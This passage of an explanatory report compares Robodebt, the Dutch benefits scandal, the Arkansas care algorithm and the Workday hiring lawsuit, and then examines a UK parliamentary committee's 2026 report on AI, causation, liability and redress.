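| **What people knew** | They had a debt, but not how Centrelink had calculated it | They were under suspicion, but not that a model had scored them | The computer had cut their hours | Employers had rejected them, often without saying whether AI had scored them |
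| **What exposed the fault** | Court cases, then compelled documents and testimony | Journalism, a regulator's inspection and sworn testimony | Court-ordered disclosure and expert knowledge | No court has established a fault |
| **Who answered** | Officials and the government | The cabinet and the tax authority | The state department | Workday, as a defendant |
| **Main consequence** | Refunds, compensation and findings of misconduct | Resignation, fines and compensation | The court struck the system down | None yet, apart from the cost of the lawsuit |

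In all three finished disputes, outsiders found the organisation's fault after obtaining material it had not volunteered. None of the organisations had exposed its own fault by explaining a decision to the person affected. Even finding the fault was rarely enough to correct it. Robodebt continued for more than two years after the tribunal explained the legal error, because the tribunal could cancel one person's debt but could not end the scheme.

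Different methods of investigation established different facts. Expert inspection revealed that the Arkansas software ignored diabetes. Documents and testimony revealed that an Australian official had misled the Ombudsman, which inspecting software could not have shown. In the Netherlands, the regulator's inspection established what information the model used, while the parliamentary committee established who had ignored the warnings. If only data scientists or only lawyers investigated an employer, they would probably miss many of its mistakes.

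#### From simple rules to machine learning

Robodebt and the Arkansas algorithm are often cited as failures of AI, although neither system learned from data. They are still relevant to AI because most of what went wrong had nothing to do with the mathematics. Officials ignored legal advice, letters left out the reasons for decisions, a contractor installed the wrong version and an office assumed that the computer was right. An employer using a learned model can make every one of these mistakes. Investigators can also use the same methods to find them, since a memo about a hiring model is as easy to read as one about Robodebt's income averaging.

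In Robodebt and the Arkansas system, the law or the designers' rules fixed a correct answer, so one case was enough to show an error in the output. A Robodebt recipient who understood the averaging could disprove her debt with her own payslips, and a disabled person in Arkansas could compare her diagnosis with the list of conditions. The applicant who scored 41 cannot check her result this way, because no rule states what her score should have been. To show that the software penalises women, she may need results from thousands of other applicants, and the Workday plaintiffs have found such data hard to get.

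The Dutch model is an intermediate case. It had learned its scores from data, but the regulator only had to find nationality on the list of inputs, not work out how the model combined them. A regulator could check a hiring model for a forbidden input in the same way, but would miss an employment gap that acts as a proxy for sex.

So explanation requirements face an easier test with simple rules than with learned scores. If Australia's government could defend a wrong division by 26 for four years, it is hard to be confident that a letter explaining a learned score would be more effective against a determined organisation. But all three governments gave people almost no usable reasons. The cases are therefore evidence against secrecy, but they don't show what would have happened if recipients had received good explanations from the start, such as those the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling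 now requires in some cases.

### The British inquiry into opacity, causation and remedy

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights spent more than a year studying whether existing law would protect people in such disputes, holding ten sessions with witnesses and receiving over 70 written submissions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concludes that gaps in the law will leave people harmed by AI without redress.

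The committee says a remedy is less likely because people often don't know that an organisation has used AI in a way that affects them, and because nobody may be able to tell why the system produced its result. The report also lists the difficulty of identifying what caused a harm as a problem with existing protections. The applicant in the hiring case faces all three problems, since she has to learn that software scored her, find out that the gap lowered the score, and prove that the lower score was the reason she didn't get the job.

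The committee also objects that the law gives developers "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm. Workday is arguing in California to keep responsibility with its customers, so the concern is realistic. But some deployers deserve the responsibility. Australia's government got averaging wrong without a developer misleading it, and an employer that sets a threshold of 60 without checking its effects cannot blame the vendor for that.

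#### Whether causation is really the obstacle

Some lawyers disagree that AI makes causation especially hard to prove. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on technology and the law, addressed civil liability for AI in July 2026. English courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's breach of duty. According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the taskforce sees no particular difficulty in applying this test to AI, because opacity is a problem in other kinds of cases too.

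The test works quite well for the applicant if someone can run the software. But for the vendor's penalty, she would have scored 63 instead of 41 and passed. She would also have passed if the employer had set its threshold at 40. Both the penalty and the threshold therefore caused the rejection. The test gives no basis for choosing between them, but none is needed if both the vendor and the employer are liable.

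Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) explains the taskforce's suggestion that, when records are missing, experts may be able to fill the gaps by experimenting with the system. If science cannot establish what caused the harm, a court might draw on *Fairchild*, a case about workers whom several employers had exposed to asbestos. The workers could not prove whose asbestos had made them ill, so the judges accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. Courts have kept this exception narrow, so it may not help a rejected applicant.

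The committee and the taskforce are largely describing different stages. The taskforce assumes a claimant who has reached court with lawyers and experts, as De Liban's clients eventually did. The committee is concerned about people who never get that far, probably including most of those wrongly rejected by a hiring system.

#### What the committee proposes

The committee recommends a dedicated AI law with duties for developers as well as users, and a single regulator that could impose sanctions. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's summary of the report, adds that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. The EU's guidelines on the GDPR make a similar point.

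Under proposals reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), organisations would have to state when they use AI that significantly affects people and what they use it for. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Prior approval might have stopped Robodebt, whose legal flaw was visible on paper before it began. But it might also have failed, because the officials who misled Cabinet and the Ombudsman could also have misled the approving body, unless that body had demanded to see the legal advice.

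The proposed regulator would also be a central contact for people with concerns about AI. This would address a weakness seen in Robodebt, where recipients could win one at a time without anyone having to examine the pattern. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, likewise argue that rules meant to prevent harm need to come with ways to correct it afterwards. A regulator that collected complaints could notice that many mothers with career breaks had received low scores from the same product, and could then demand the vendor's data. New York's experience suggests that it would also need to look for cases itself.

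None of this is law yet. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline has passed without any commitments.
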